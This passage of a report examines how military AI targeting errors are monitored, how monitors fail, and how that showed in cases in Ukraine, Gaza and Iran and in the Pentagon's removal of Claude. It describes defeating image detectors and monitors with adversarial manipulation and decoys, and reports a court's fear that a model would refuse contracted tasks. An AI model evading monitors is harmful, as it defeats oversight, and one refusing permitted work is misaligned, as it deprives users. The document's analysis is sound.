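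An error detection method must be fast enough for the weapon that uses it. The faster method took 1.4 to 3 milliseconds per object. The exact method took four to six minutes for a whole test set, which would be acceptable for reviewing a list of buildings but too slow for a drone in its final approach.

### Camouflage and deception

Leiva and colleagues also simulated an attacker who makes three of the six models give the same wrong label. When the attack affected 90% of objects, the vote's average F1 fell to 0.35. The method that looked for consistency scored higher, at 0.42, because it accepts or rejects a model's labels for a whole class of objects rather than just counting votes. The simulation changed the models' outputs in software, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to fool three models at once with paint or netting.

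Physical deception is possible but less dependable. Andrew Du and colleagues (2022) placed printed patterns on and around cars and filmed them from a drone. The patterns made an image recogniser less likely to detect the cars, though the effect varied with the conditions. Monitors can also be deceived. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (2017) defeated all ten of the methods they examined for detecting manipulated images by designing the manipulation to evade the detector. Their attacks were digital, and an enemy would usually know less about a monitor than they knew about the detectors, at least until it captured one.

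Decoys are a problem for out-of-distribution detectors even if the enemy knows nothing about the software. A good inflatable tank looks like the tanks in the training data, so the detector scores it as familiar, and several models will agree on the label. Checking for heat, movement or radio traffic is more useful, although an enemy can add a heater to a decoy.

### False alarms over a whole flight

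Tests measure errors per image, but a drone records thousands of images in a flight. For example, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per image, on a drone that records 10 images a second, would check 6,000 images in 10 minutes and raise 6 false alarms on average. If every alarm ended the mission and alarms occurred at random, only about one flight in 400 would last the full 10 minutes. The 95% threshold common in research would raise 300 false alarms in the same flight, because it rejects 5% of familiar images.

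Designers can require five alarms in a row before the weapon reacts, which adds about half a second. This removes brief false alarms but not persistent ones. It would remove practically all false alarms if they were independent, but consecutive images are nearly identical, so an odd roof or a column of smoke that triggers one false alarm may trigger twenty.

Requiring five alarms also delays warnings about real errors. The table shows the average wait at 10 images a second, assuming that the monitor detects or misses an error in each image independently.

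| Chance of flagging a real error in one image | Wait for one alarm | Wait for five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 50% | 0.2 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 19% | 0.5 seconds | 8 minutes |

At the 19% rate that Leiva and colleagues measured, a drone 20 seconds from its target would almost certainly hit it before enough alarms had sounded. Acting on a single alarm would be quick enough but would bring back the six false alarms. In practice the wait for alarms could be longer, because a monitor that misses an error in one image will often miss it in the next.

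False-alarm rates also change with the surroundings. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (2026) describes a test for microphones used to detect drones. It sets the threshold so that 1% or 5% of one kind of background noise causes a false alarm, then measures the false-alarm rate on other kinds of noise at the same threshold. Monitors for weapons need a similar test. If a rate of 0.1% over fields rose to 2% over a burning town, the six false alarms would become 120.

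*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) shows how misleading a single figure can be. One recognition model's detections in aerial images were correct 92.6% of the time, but it found only 2.3% of the objects. A manufacturer that published only the 92.6% figure would be truthful but would hide that the model is nearly useless. Another model produced 2.2 false detections for every true one.

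### The missing reference answer

Auto GCAS can compare an aircraft's path with a map of the ground, and engineers can tell afterwards from the flight data whether it intervened needlessly. No sensor measures whether a person is a combatant, because that depends on the person's role and actions, and a surrendering soldier may look much like one who is fighting. During the attack, the monitor therefore has no correct answer to compare the label with and has to use a substitute.

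| Method | What it compares the situation with | Example of an error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and count | Numbers set by a commander | A civilian car inside the permitted area |
| Runtime assurance | A map and a model of the aircraft | Any wrong target on a safe flight path |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Training images | A civilian car of a familiar type |
| Conformal prediction | Images that people labelled earlier | A type of vehicle that was rare in those images |
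| Comparison of models | The labels from other models | A mistake that all the models make |

Suppose a family drives the same model of pickup truck as a local armed group. The image resembles the training data, confidence is high, and every classifier identifies the truck as the kind the group uses. Every monitor in the table would permit an attack inside the set area, and the attack would be wrong. A person with the same image might make the same mistake, but could at least ask whether anyone had seen the truck that morning.

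Designers can partly avoid the problem by having the weapon check something measurable. A missile that homes in on radar can check that the radar is still transmitting. A ship's gun can check that an object is approaching at the speed of a missile. A drone can refuse any target within 500 m of a hospital on its map. Such checks are easier to devise for missiles, ships and radars than for people on foot. They are more dependable than a judgement about people, but they can still miss errors, because a civilian airport also has radar and a field hospital may be missing from the map.

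Even after the attack, the army may not learn what the target was, because the drone has destroyed its camera and the site may be burnt or in enemy hands. In a simulated city, researchers know what every object is because the simulator created it. In combat, an army can estimate its error rate and tell whether its monitor works only if someone investigates a fair sample of the places it has struck.

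### What the weapon does after an alarm

A monitor is useful only if the weapon can then do something safer. Each fallback has its own requirements:

- Returning to base takes fuel, navigation and a crew willing to receive an armed drone that has just reported a fault.
- Loitering gives a person time to look, but only until the battery runs down, and the drone may be above other people by then.
- Self-destruction keeps the weapon out of enemy hands but scatters fragments over whatever is below.
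- Self-deactivation leaves an explosive on the ground that should no longer go off by itself, although it remains dangerous to handle.

Armed forces have the longest record of such mechanisms with landmines and cluster submunitions, the small bombs that a larger one scatters. American scatterable mines have a timer that should blow them up after hours or days. If it fails, the battery runs down within about four months and the mine can no longer fire. One treaty requires this backup for some mines. The Pentagon has estimated that the timer fails in about one mine in 10,000. American forces used about 118,000 such mines in the 1991 Gulf War, so about 12 should have failed. GAO reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found nearly 2,000 unexploded, which implies a failure rate of at least 1.7%.

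The claimed and estimated failure rates also differ for the Israeli M85 submunition. Its supporters said its self-destruct device kept the failure rate below 1%, but Colin King and colleagues (2007) studied strike sites in southern Lebanon and estimated a rate of about 10%. Soft ground, vegetation and rough handling can all stop a mechanism that worked on a test range.

These devices are much simpler than a drone's, so the percentages may not apply to drones. A drone can test its own circuits in flight, which a mine can't, but it also has more parts that can fail. If 10,000 drones a year had to destroy themselves, a failure rate of 1.7% would leave 170 armed, and a rate of 10% would leave 1,000. The mines' battery is a better model for drones than the timer, because the timer has to work for the mine to become safe, while the battery only has to run out. Designers could make a drone's fuse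 depend on continuous power, so that most breakdowns would leave the drone unable to explode.

### Losing contact and forging commands

Jamming can keep a stop command from reaching a weapon, but a weapon that aborted whenever it lost contact would be easy to defeat. One compromise is to give the weapon permissions that expire. If each permission lasts 60 seconds, a drone can cross a short jammed zone, and an operator who loses contact with it knows that it will abort within a minute. A longer permission would let an error continue for longer after contact is lost.

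An enemy might also try to send a false stop command, but cryptography offers good protection against this. The operator's equipment adds a code that only someone with the secret key can calculate, and a running number lets the drone reject an old command that an enemy has recorded and sent again. An enemy could still extract a key from a captured drone, so each drone should have its own. Cryptography doesn't prevent jamming, which can keep a genuine stop command from reaching the drone.

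Commanders who worry that an enemy will forge the stop command may ask for a weapon without one. This is dangerous because a weapon that can't be stopped can kill people at the wrong target, which is worse than losing a drone to a forged command. Weak security is therefore a reason to improve the code, not to remove the command.

### Systems that keep learning

Most recognition software stays the same between updates. Ayeza Areej's commentary *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, distinguishes it from software that keeps learning from new data in the field. Such software could adapt to a new camouflage pattern within days. But its certificate covers only the version that testers examined, and an enemy can use decoys and electronic warfare to distort the data it learns from. The commentary names no weapon that already learns this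 way.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that software that advises commanders may drift without its operators noticing. They also point out that the American directive on autonomous weapons doesn't define how large an update must be to require new tests, or how often to retest a system that keeps learning.

A monitor that compares each version only with the previous one can miss slow drift. If accuracy falls by half a percentage point a week and the alarm threshold is two points, the alarm never goes off, although accuracy is 13 points lower after half a year. Comparing every version with the original on the same test images would set off the alarm in the fifth week. These images must stay out of the training data, and someone has to add images of new kinds of vehicles and terrain as the war changes.

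If an out-of-distribution detector learns from the same field data as the weapon's recogniser, it will come to classify whatever inputs the enemy has been supplying as familiar. Keeping the detector fixed avoids this but causes more false alarms as the surroundings change. An army can instead freeze both the detector and the recogniser during operations and release tested updates at intervals, but any error in the frozen version then recurs in every drone until the next update.

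## What recent wars show about errors in use

After an attack, someone has to work out what the weapon hit and why. Wreckage shows what a weapon carried, but rarely what its software did in the last seconds. Officials often know the most and have reasons to keep quiet. Anonymous insiders can reveal what officials withhold, though outsiders can't tell how much those insiders saw. Manufacturers know their products but want to sell them or avoid blame. Most public information about AI targeting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran comes from these sources, and they often disagree.

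### Why jamming favours onboard target selection

The pilot of a radio-controlled attack drone must receive its video and send it commands. A jammer drowns out the commands with a stronger signal. In open air, a radio signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the drone is 10 km from its pilot and 100 m from an equally powerful jammer on the target, the jammer's signal reaches it 10,000 times stronger than the pilot's. The link therefore tends to fail just before impact.

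One solution to jamming is to let the drone finish the attack without its pilot. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and the software steers towards it, so a person still chooses the target. If jamming starts 300 m from the target and the drone flies at 20 m/s, it flies without the pilot for 15 seconds. If stronger jammers cover 3 km, that rises to 150 seconds, long enough for a lorry at 30 km/h to drive 1.25 km. The pilot would also have to mark the lorry from so far away that it might be only a few dots on the screen. If the lorry is too far away to mark, the drone has to find a target itself or abandon the attack.

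Jamming makes onboard target selection attractive but not necessary. Outlook India points out that a drone can navigate without a radio link and still attack only a target that an operator has approved. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, though the cable limits the drones' range and can snag.

Russia appears to have started letting some drones decide on strikes without a person. Головне в Україні's *NYT*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times investigation, says earlier Russian drones used AI mainly to steer the final approach under jamming, after a person had decided on the strike. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the onboard computer made the whole decision in the drones Russia tested over Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026.

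### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Ukraine may have tried full autonomy earlier. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (New Scientist, June 2026) reported a test from about two years before. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, speaking at a press event organised by a Ukrainian embassy. He said that a military unit sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, and that they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then entered "Terminator mode", in which software searched an area and attacked whatever it recognised.

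Kokhanovskyy described these drones as operating without a communications link by design. "There is no connection to the drone at all," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire instead describes them as cut off from their link, which suggests that they lost contact and carried on. Without a connection, nobody could watch the video or abort an attack, so the unit had to rely on its choice of area. A person walking at 5 km/h covers more than 800 m in the ten minutes the drones took to arrive.

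There is little evidence of what the drones hit, and nobody filmed the attacks. The unit later sent piloted drones, which found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The unit concluded that the ten drones had destroyed them, but other weapons were in use on that front, and so few targets don't account for all ten drones. If a drone had attacked a soldier who was surrendering, the later flights would probably not have revealed it.

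Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, according to Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026), and the Ukrainian defence ministry did not answer questions about it. The date is also uncertain. He placed the test within a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but Ukraine's counter-offensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 its troops were defending Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the claim as unconfirmed in August. The manufacturer's second-hand account makes it plausible that Ukraine tried such a weapon, but gives almost no information about how often the weapon was wrong.

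Kokhanovskyy said Ukraine never used the technology on a larger scale. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* attributes this to a defence ministry ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. If so, Ukraine held back a weapon it had already tried, even though it was fighting for its survival. It may have lost little by doing so, since the same article quotes Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, as saying that human control is still more effective.

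Ukrainian officials are discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the ban. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Russia's progress or better software could explain why Ukraine is reconsidering the ban.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

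On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The deaths became public at once, but the role of software emerged only in August, through findings by The New York Times that Tom's Hardware summarises in *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Russian operators had launched the drone towards the petrol station, and onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks then chose the exact point to hit.

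Ukrainian investigators based this conclusion on several findings:

- The wreckage contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs.
- The drone flew with about five others, and Ukrainian air defence detected no radio traffic from any of them.
- The drones had no antennas for remote control, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.
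- The data on recovered computers was not encrypted. It included images of the terrain and code listing the types of object to attack.

Together the findings make autonomous targeting likely, though each alone could be explained another way. The computer may have been used only for navigation, and a drone on a fibre-optic cable would also be silent and need no antenna. The code shows what the software could do, but doesn't prove what it did on this flight.

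These accounts also come almost entirely from Ukraine. Its officials examined the wreckage, chose what to show reporters and have an interest in tighter controls on exports to Russia. Nvidia confirmed the hardware but not how the drone used it, and Outlook India notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed autonomous targeting.

Even if the investigators are right, the software may have identified its target correctly. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A monitor that predicts collisions, like the one on American F-16s, addresses this kind of fault. But without the fault, the drone would have attacked propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, as its operators intended, and could have killed more people. The case is therefore much better evidence that nobody could stop the drone than that its software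 misidentified its target.

With no radio link, the operators could neither abort the attack nor see the drone fall short. They could have stopped it only before launch, when nothing indicated that it would hit a building. To learn of the failure, they would have needed spies, satellite images or Ukrainian news reports, which Moscow has reason to dismiss. This left the evidence of the error with Ukraine, although only Russia could suspend the weapon.

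There is no public sign that Russia did so. Ukraine changed its defences instead, hanging about 390 km of anti-drone netting in and around Zaporizhzhia and propping plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If the sheets work, they could also cause new errors, because a drone that can't recognise a propane tank may attack something else that resembles one.

### Lavender in Gaza

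The errors attributed to Israel's targeting software became public through insiders. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a program called Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

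The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the data behind each name.

A random check is a sensible way to measure errors, but the 10% figure is only a rough estimate. With 300 names in the sample, sampling error alone would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 14%. The staff could check Lavender's answers only against other intelligence, so they would have missed any mistakes the two shared. The officers also said that the score needed to mark someone as a target changed with the demand for targets. A lower threshold brings in more doubtful cases, so the error rate probably rose whenever commanders wanted longer lists.

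The check also covered only whether a person belonged to an armed group, not whether he was at home when the bomb fell or who was with him. Abraham's sources said officers sometimes bombed a house after the target had left, because nobody checked again before the attack. The people Lavender wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

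At an error rate of 10%, a list of 37,000 names would include 3,700 people listed in error. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and it also killed many people who were never on it.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman, but not that it had mistaken a teacher for a fighter with the same name. Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

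The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. But The Guardian reported on a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University by an officer who led AI work in Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups through their similarity to known ones, and stressed that people make the decisions. The talk counts against the army's denial, but the 10% and 20-second figures still come only from unnamed insiders.

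If the officers' account is right, the army found Lavender's errors before it used the program widely and accepted them, so more monitoring would not have changed its decision. The officers said the army later stopped marking low-ranking militants in large numbers for attacks on their homes, but they did not attribute the change to a newly discovered fault. They said it was partly due to American pressure. By then it was also harder to match people to addresses, because most of the population had fled and many homes were in ruins.

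In November 2023, Israeli soldiers using facial recognition at a checkpoint in Gaza mistakenly detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha. They questioned him and released him after about two days, and he later told The New York Times what had happened. Someone whom software wrongly selects for arrest may be able to contest the mistake, unlike someone it wrongly selects for bombing.

### Iran and the school in Minab

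On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* identifies them as two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

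US Central Command, which ran the campaign, claimed that its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. American analysts had prepared many of the targets years earlier, so reviewing a target could have taken longer than that. Still, officials told reporters that the pace had reduced the time for final checks.

The school building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Several accounts together show how long the mistake remained open to correction:

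| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound |
| 2016 | Images show a fence between them and a separate school entrance |
| 2018 | Images show painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst records changes at the site in a digital tool |
| After 2019 | Others review the building several times without updating the target database |
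| 2026 | The United States attacks it |

The images from 2013 and 2016 appear in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. People familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry anonymously described the analyst's remark in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). They said the analyst's tool was not connected to the official database the armed forces use to develop targets, a 1980s system that often relies on manual entries. Targeting officials were using seven-year-old images.

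An abort can fail because a supervisor has only seconds to order it. In this case, there were about seven years in which to intervene, but the warning never reached anyone who could remove the target. Newer Tomahawks can receive instructions in flight, so commanders might still have corrected the strike after launch if any of them had doubted the target.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises CNN's reporting on a second failure. Three people familiar with the decisions said that the targeting system carried alerts that some records were out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway to move quickly. Analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets first, which left fixed sites largely unchecked.

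Such an alert is of limited use if it applies to much of the target list. If 600 of 1,000 targets had one, a commander who refused to strike them would lose 60% of the opening attack, and he could not tell from the alert alone which of the 600 was a school. Someone has to look at each site again. Starting in 2017, American intelligence staff took more than a year to update several thousand old targets in North Korea. The United States chose when to open its campaign against Iran, so it could in principle have waited for more checks.

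Nobody has publicly established that AI caused the strike on the school. Unnamed officials say that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System and expected it to spot old or conflicting information. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence and helps staff process targets. If the officials are right, this was automation bias, but there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or selected the school on its own. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Palantir denied responsibility for the data its software uses and for spotting faults in the intelligence.

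The wrong record could have led to the same strike without any AI. Software may still have contributed by letting staff process targets faster than they could check them. To judge that, investigators would have to establish whether a slower campaign would have included the school as a target, and whether military staff would have checked the building again. Neither is clear from the public accounts.

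The official findings remain unpublished. Investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. In June President Trump said it might never be possible to determine fault and that he didn't think the United States was to blame. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible, but the US government denied responsibility. In mid-October a Pentagon official said the inquiry was ongoing, while unnamed sources said advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the report back until after the November elections. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of its completion, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon called the inquiry unfinished.

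The known responses were to add software. Palantir developed tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and in June the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project. An automated comparison with public maps might have flagged the school. But the earlier alerts about old records did not stop the strikes, so another alert will help only if commanders act on it. The Pentagon had also cut around 90% of the staff who work to prevent and investigate civilian harm, according to ProPublica, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one before officials refilled a few posts.

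### How the errors came to light

| Case | Main evidence | Time until the software's reported role became public | Known change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian test, about 2024 | A manufacturer's second-hand account | About two years | No wider use, because of a ban |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Wreckage that Ukraine examined | More than a month | None by Russia |
| Lavender, from October 2023 | Unnamed officers, whom the army contradicts | About six months | Fewer low-ranking targets, mainly for other reasons |
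| Minab, February 2026 | Satellite images and unnamed officials | Months, and still in dispute | Added checks, no known suspension |

The public learned of the harm, or of the software's part in it, only after the attacks, but the armed forces sometimes knew earlier. An American analyst had noticed the changes in Minab, and according to the insiders, Israeli staff had measured Lavender's errors. Better sensors would not have helped in either case, because nobody decided to act on the information. In Zaporizhzhia, the side that launched the drone had no way to watch it.

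Where an error happens also affects whether it becomes public. Zaporizhzhia is a Ukrainian-controlled city with investigators and reporters. Iran's government had a strong motive to publicise the deaths in Minab. Israel has kept foreign journalists from working independently in Gaza, and hardly anyone can safely inspect a front line like the one near Chasiv Yar. Known errors therefore overrepresent attacks on cities and attacks that kill many people at once.

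How quickly an army investigates an error also depends on who the victims are. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza, six of them foreigners. Within four days the army had published its findings and dismissed two officers. There is no public evidence that AI selected their cars as targets, but the case shows how quickly an army can establish what happened when foreign governments demand an answer, as they rarely did for families in Gaza.

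Errors that supervisors catch in time cause no damage or deaths for outsiders to discover, so these cases can't show how often supervision works. Suppose that outsiders hear of one wrong attack in ten and know of 90, so there were 900 in total. If supervisors catch 10% of wrong targets, there were 1,000 wrong targets. If they catch 95%, there were 18,000. Outsiders can't tell which is true because they would know of the same 90 attacks in both cases.

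Reviewers almost certainly caught some errors. The analysts who updated Iranian targets before the war probably removed some wrong ones, and their colleagues may have done the same for North Korea. Abraham's sources also said that checks took longer in the first weeks than they did later, and those longer checks may have stopped some attacks. If an army recorded each target its reviewers refused and the reason, it could count the errors they caught, or at least those it later recognised as errors.

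In May 2021 the Israeli army released footage of a strike in Gaza that it had called off after noticing children nearby. The footage shows that a strike can be aborted when a person is watching and the communications link works. But an army chooses which recordings to release, and the supervisors in this one noticed bystanders, which is easier than noticing that software has marked the wrong person as a target.

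## Fielded systems that were suspended or removed

An army that calls off one strike can still use the same system for the next. In a few cases since 2024, an army or a supplier has stopped the use of a military AI system altogether, or tried to. The best documented case is the Pentagon's removal of Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Claude answers questions, summarises documents and writes computer code in response to written instructions, called prompts. The Pentagon used it for decision support.

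### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts both sides accepted. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

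In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a clause permitting all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

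The Pentagon held that no company should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that officers would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*, he wanted to be able to shoot down a swarm of enemy drones without asking Amodei's permission. In a memo of 2 March 2026, he wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a recent operation.

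Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found little evidence for these fears. Anthropic cannot change a model, switch it off or see the prompts once it has delivered the model to the military. Its two limits existed only in the contract. The evidence did not establish whether the executive's question concerned the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the task, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. If the executive doubted Claude's ability, the question was the kind of warning that a military looking for errors should want.

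Anthropic's lack of access reassured the judge, but it also made errors harder to find. The military version of Claude includes a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The engineers who know the model best would learn of a mistake only if someone in the military told them.

### An order to stop on the eve of a war

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that excludes a supplier from defence systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. The threats implied that Claude was both dangerous and indispensable.

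Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and other heavy users six months to phase them out. Hegseth formalized the supply chain designation on 3 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then issued a memo ordering staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the memo to 5 March, which puts the deadline at 1 September. The federal appeals court in Washington dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

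The war against Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Futurism's *Killer Claude* relays a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Claude to select targets in Iran within hours of the announcement. It also cites Washington Post sources who said Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had included Claude since 2024, produced coordinates for missile strikes and ranked targets by importance. McNamee reports in the news site Capital Brief that two of the Post's sources said the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready.

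All of this comes from unnamed sources. In early March, Reuters could not determine whether the armed forces had used Maven in the strikes on Iran (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, 2026). Later accounts from officials support the claim that they did, but Claude's role is less clear. A coordinate from Maven may come from a database that Claude merely searched. The South Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, describes Claude in a more modest role, sorting and analysing information. An error in a summary may mislead an analyst who still checks the original, while an error in a ranking can determine which targets anyone looks at. Nobody has publicly shown that Claude contributed to the strike on the school in Minab.

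### Seven months to remove one model

Civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster. On the day of Trump's order, the government's personnel office blocked access to it, and the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. Many employees at these agencies used Claude as a separate tool, so an administrator could block it and they could go back to working without it.

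Other software at the Pentagon relied on Claude. Reuters reported that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's technology. (A workflow is a fixed series of steps, such as collecting reports on a site, summarising them and passing the summary to an analyst.) One source said Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of Maven. The secret networks also had no ready substitute, since Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). The magazine quotes Michael describing a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders when they realised how dependent they might be on one company.

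A further Pentagon memo in March allowed exemptions. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* reports that a unit could keep Claude past the deadline for critical work that had no viable alternative, if senior leaders approved a plan to reduce the risk. The memo prioritised removing Claude from systems for nuclear weapons and missile defence. Contractors also had 180 days to certify that they had stopped using Anthropic's products. Franklin Turner, a lawyer for government contractors, said most would find this hard because they may not know whether a component contains code from Anthropic.

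On 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and said Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By early October, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a spokesperson in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. That was about 220 days after Trump's order and five weeks after the deadline. iNews24 puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to Claude being part of several systems.

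The replacements include OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said Maven's users liked new versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He had fought the dispute with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the change as an improvement, and he gave no figures on errors. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but blamed the government's AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email. The remark is therefore weak evidence about the models.

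### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on the same day in March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In the California case, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, but she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers, and the removal continued throughout both cases. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI during a war than to one company's financial losses.

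On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that on 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government had also discussed working with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, which she found hard to reconcile with the fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own products. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she permanently blocked the designation under the first law.

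The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that because Anthropic admits to training Claude to refuse some tasks, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a later version would refuse tasks the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law applied regardless of intent.

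Both courts considered that nobody can fully predict a language model's behaviour. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other such model. If unpredictability were the reason for removing Claude, the Pentagon would have to explain why it chose replacements that are also unpredictable. The fear that a supplier will add unwanted refusals applies more to some companies than others, but it concerns a model doing too little rather than picking a wrong target.

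For now the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but other agencies may still use Claude. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not return Claude to the Pentagon, because Lin's order accepts that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

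### Replacing the model and keeping the platform

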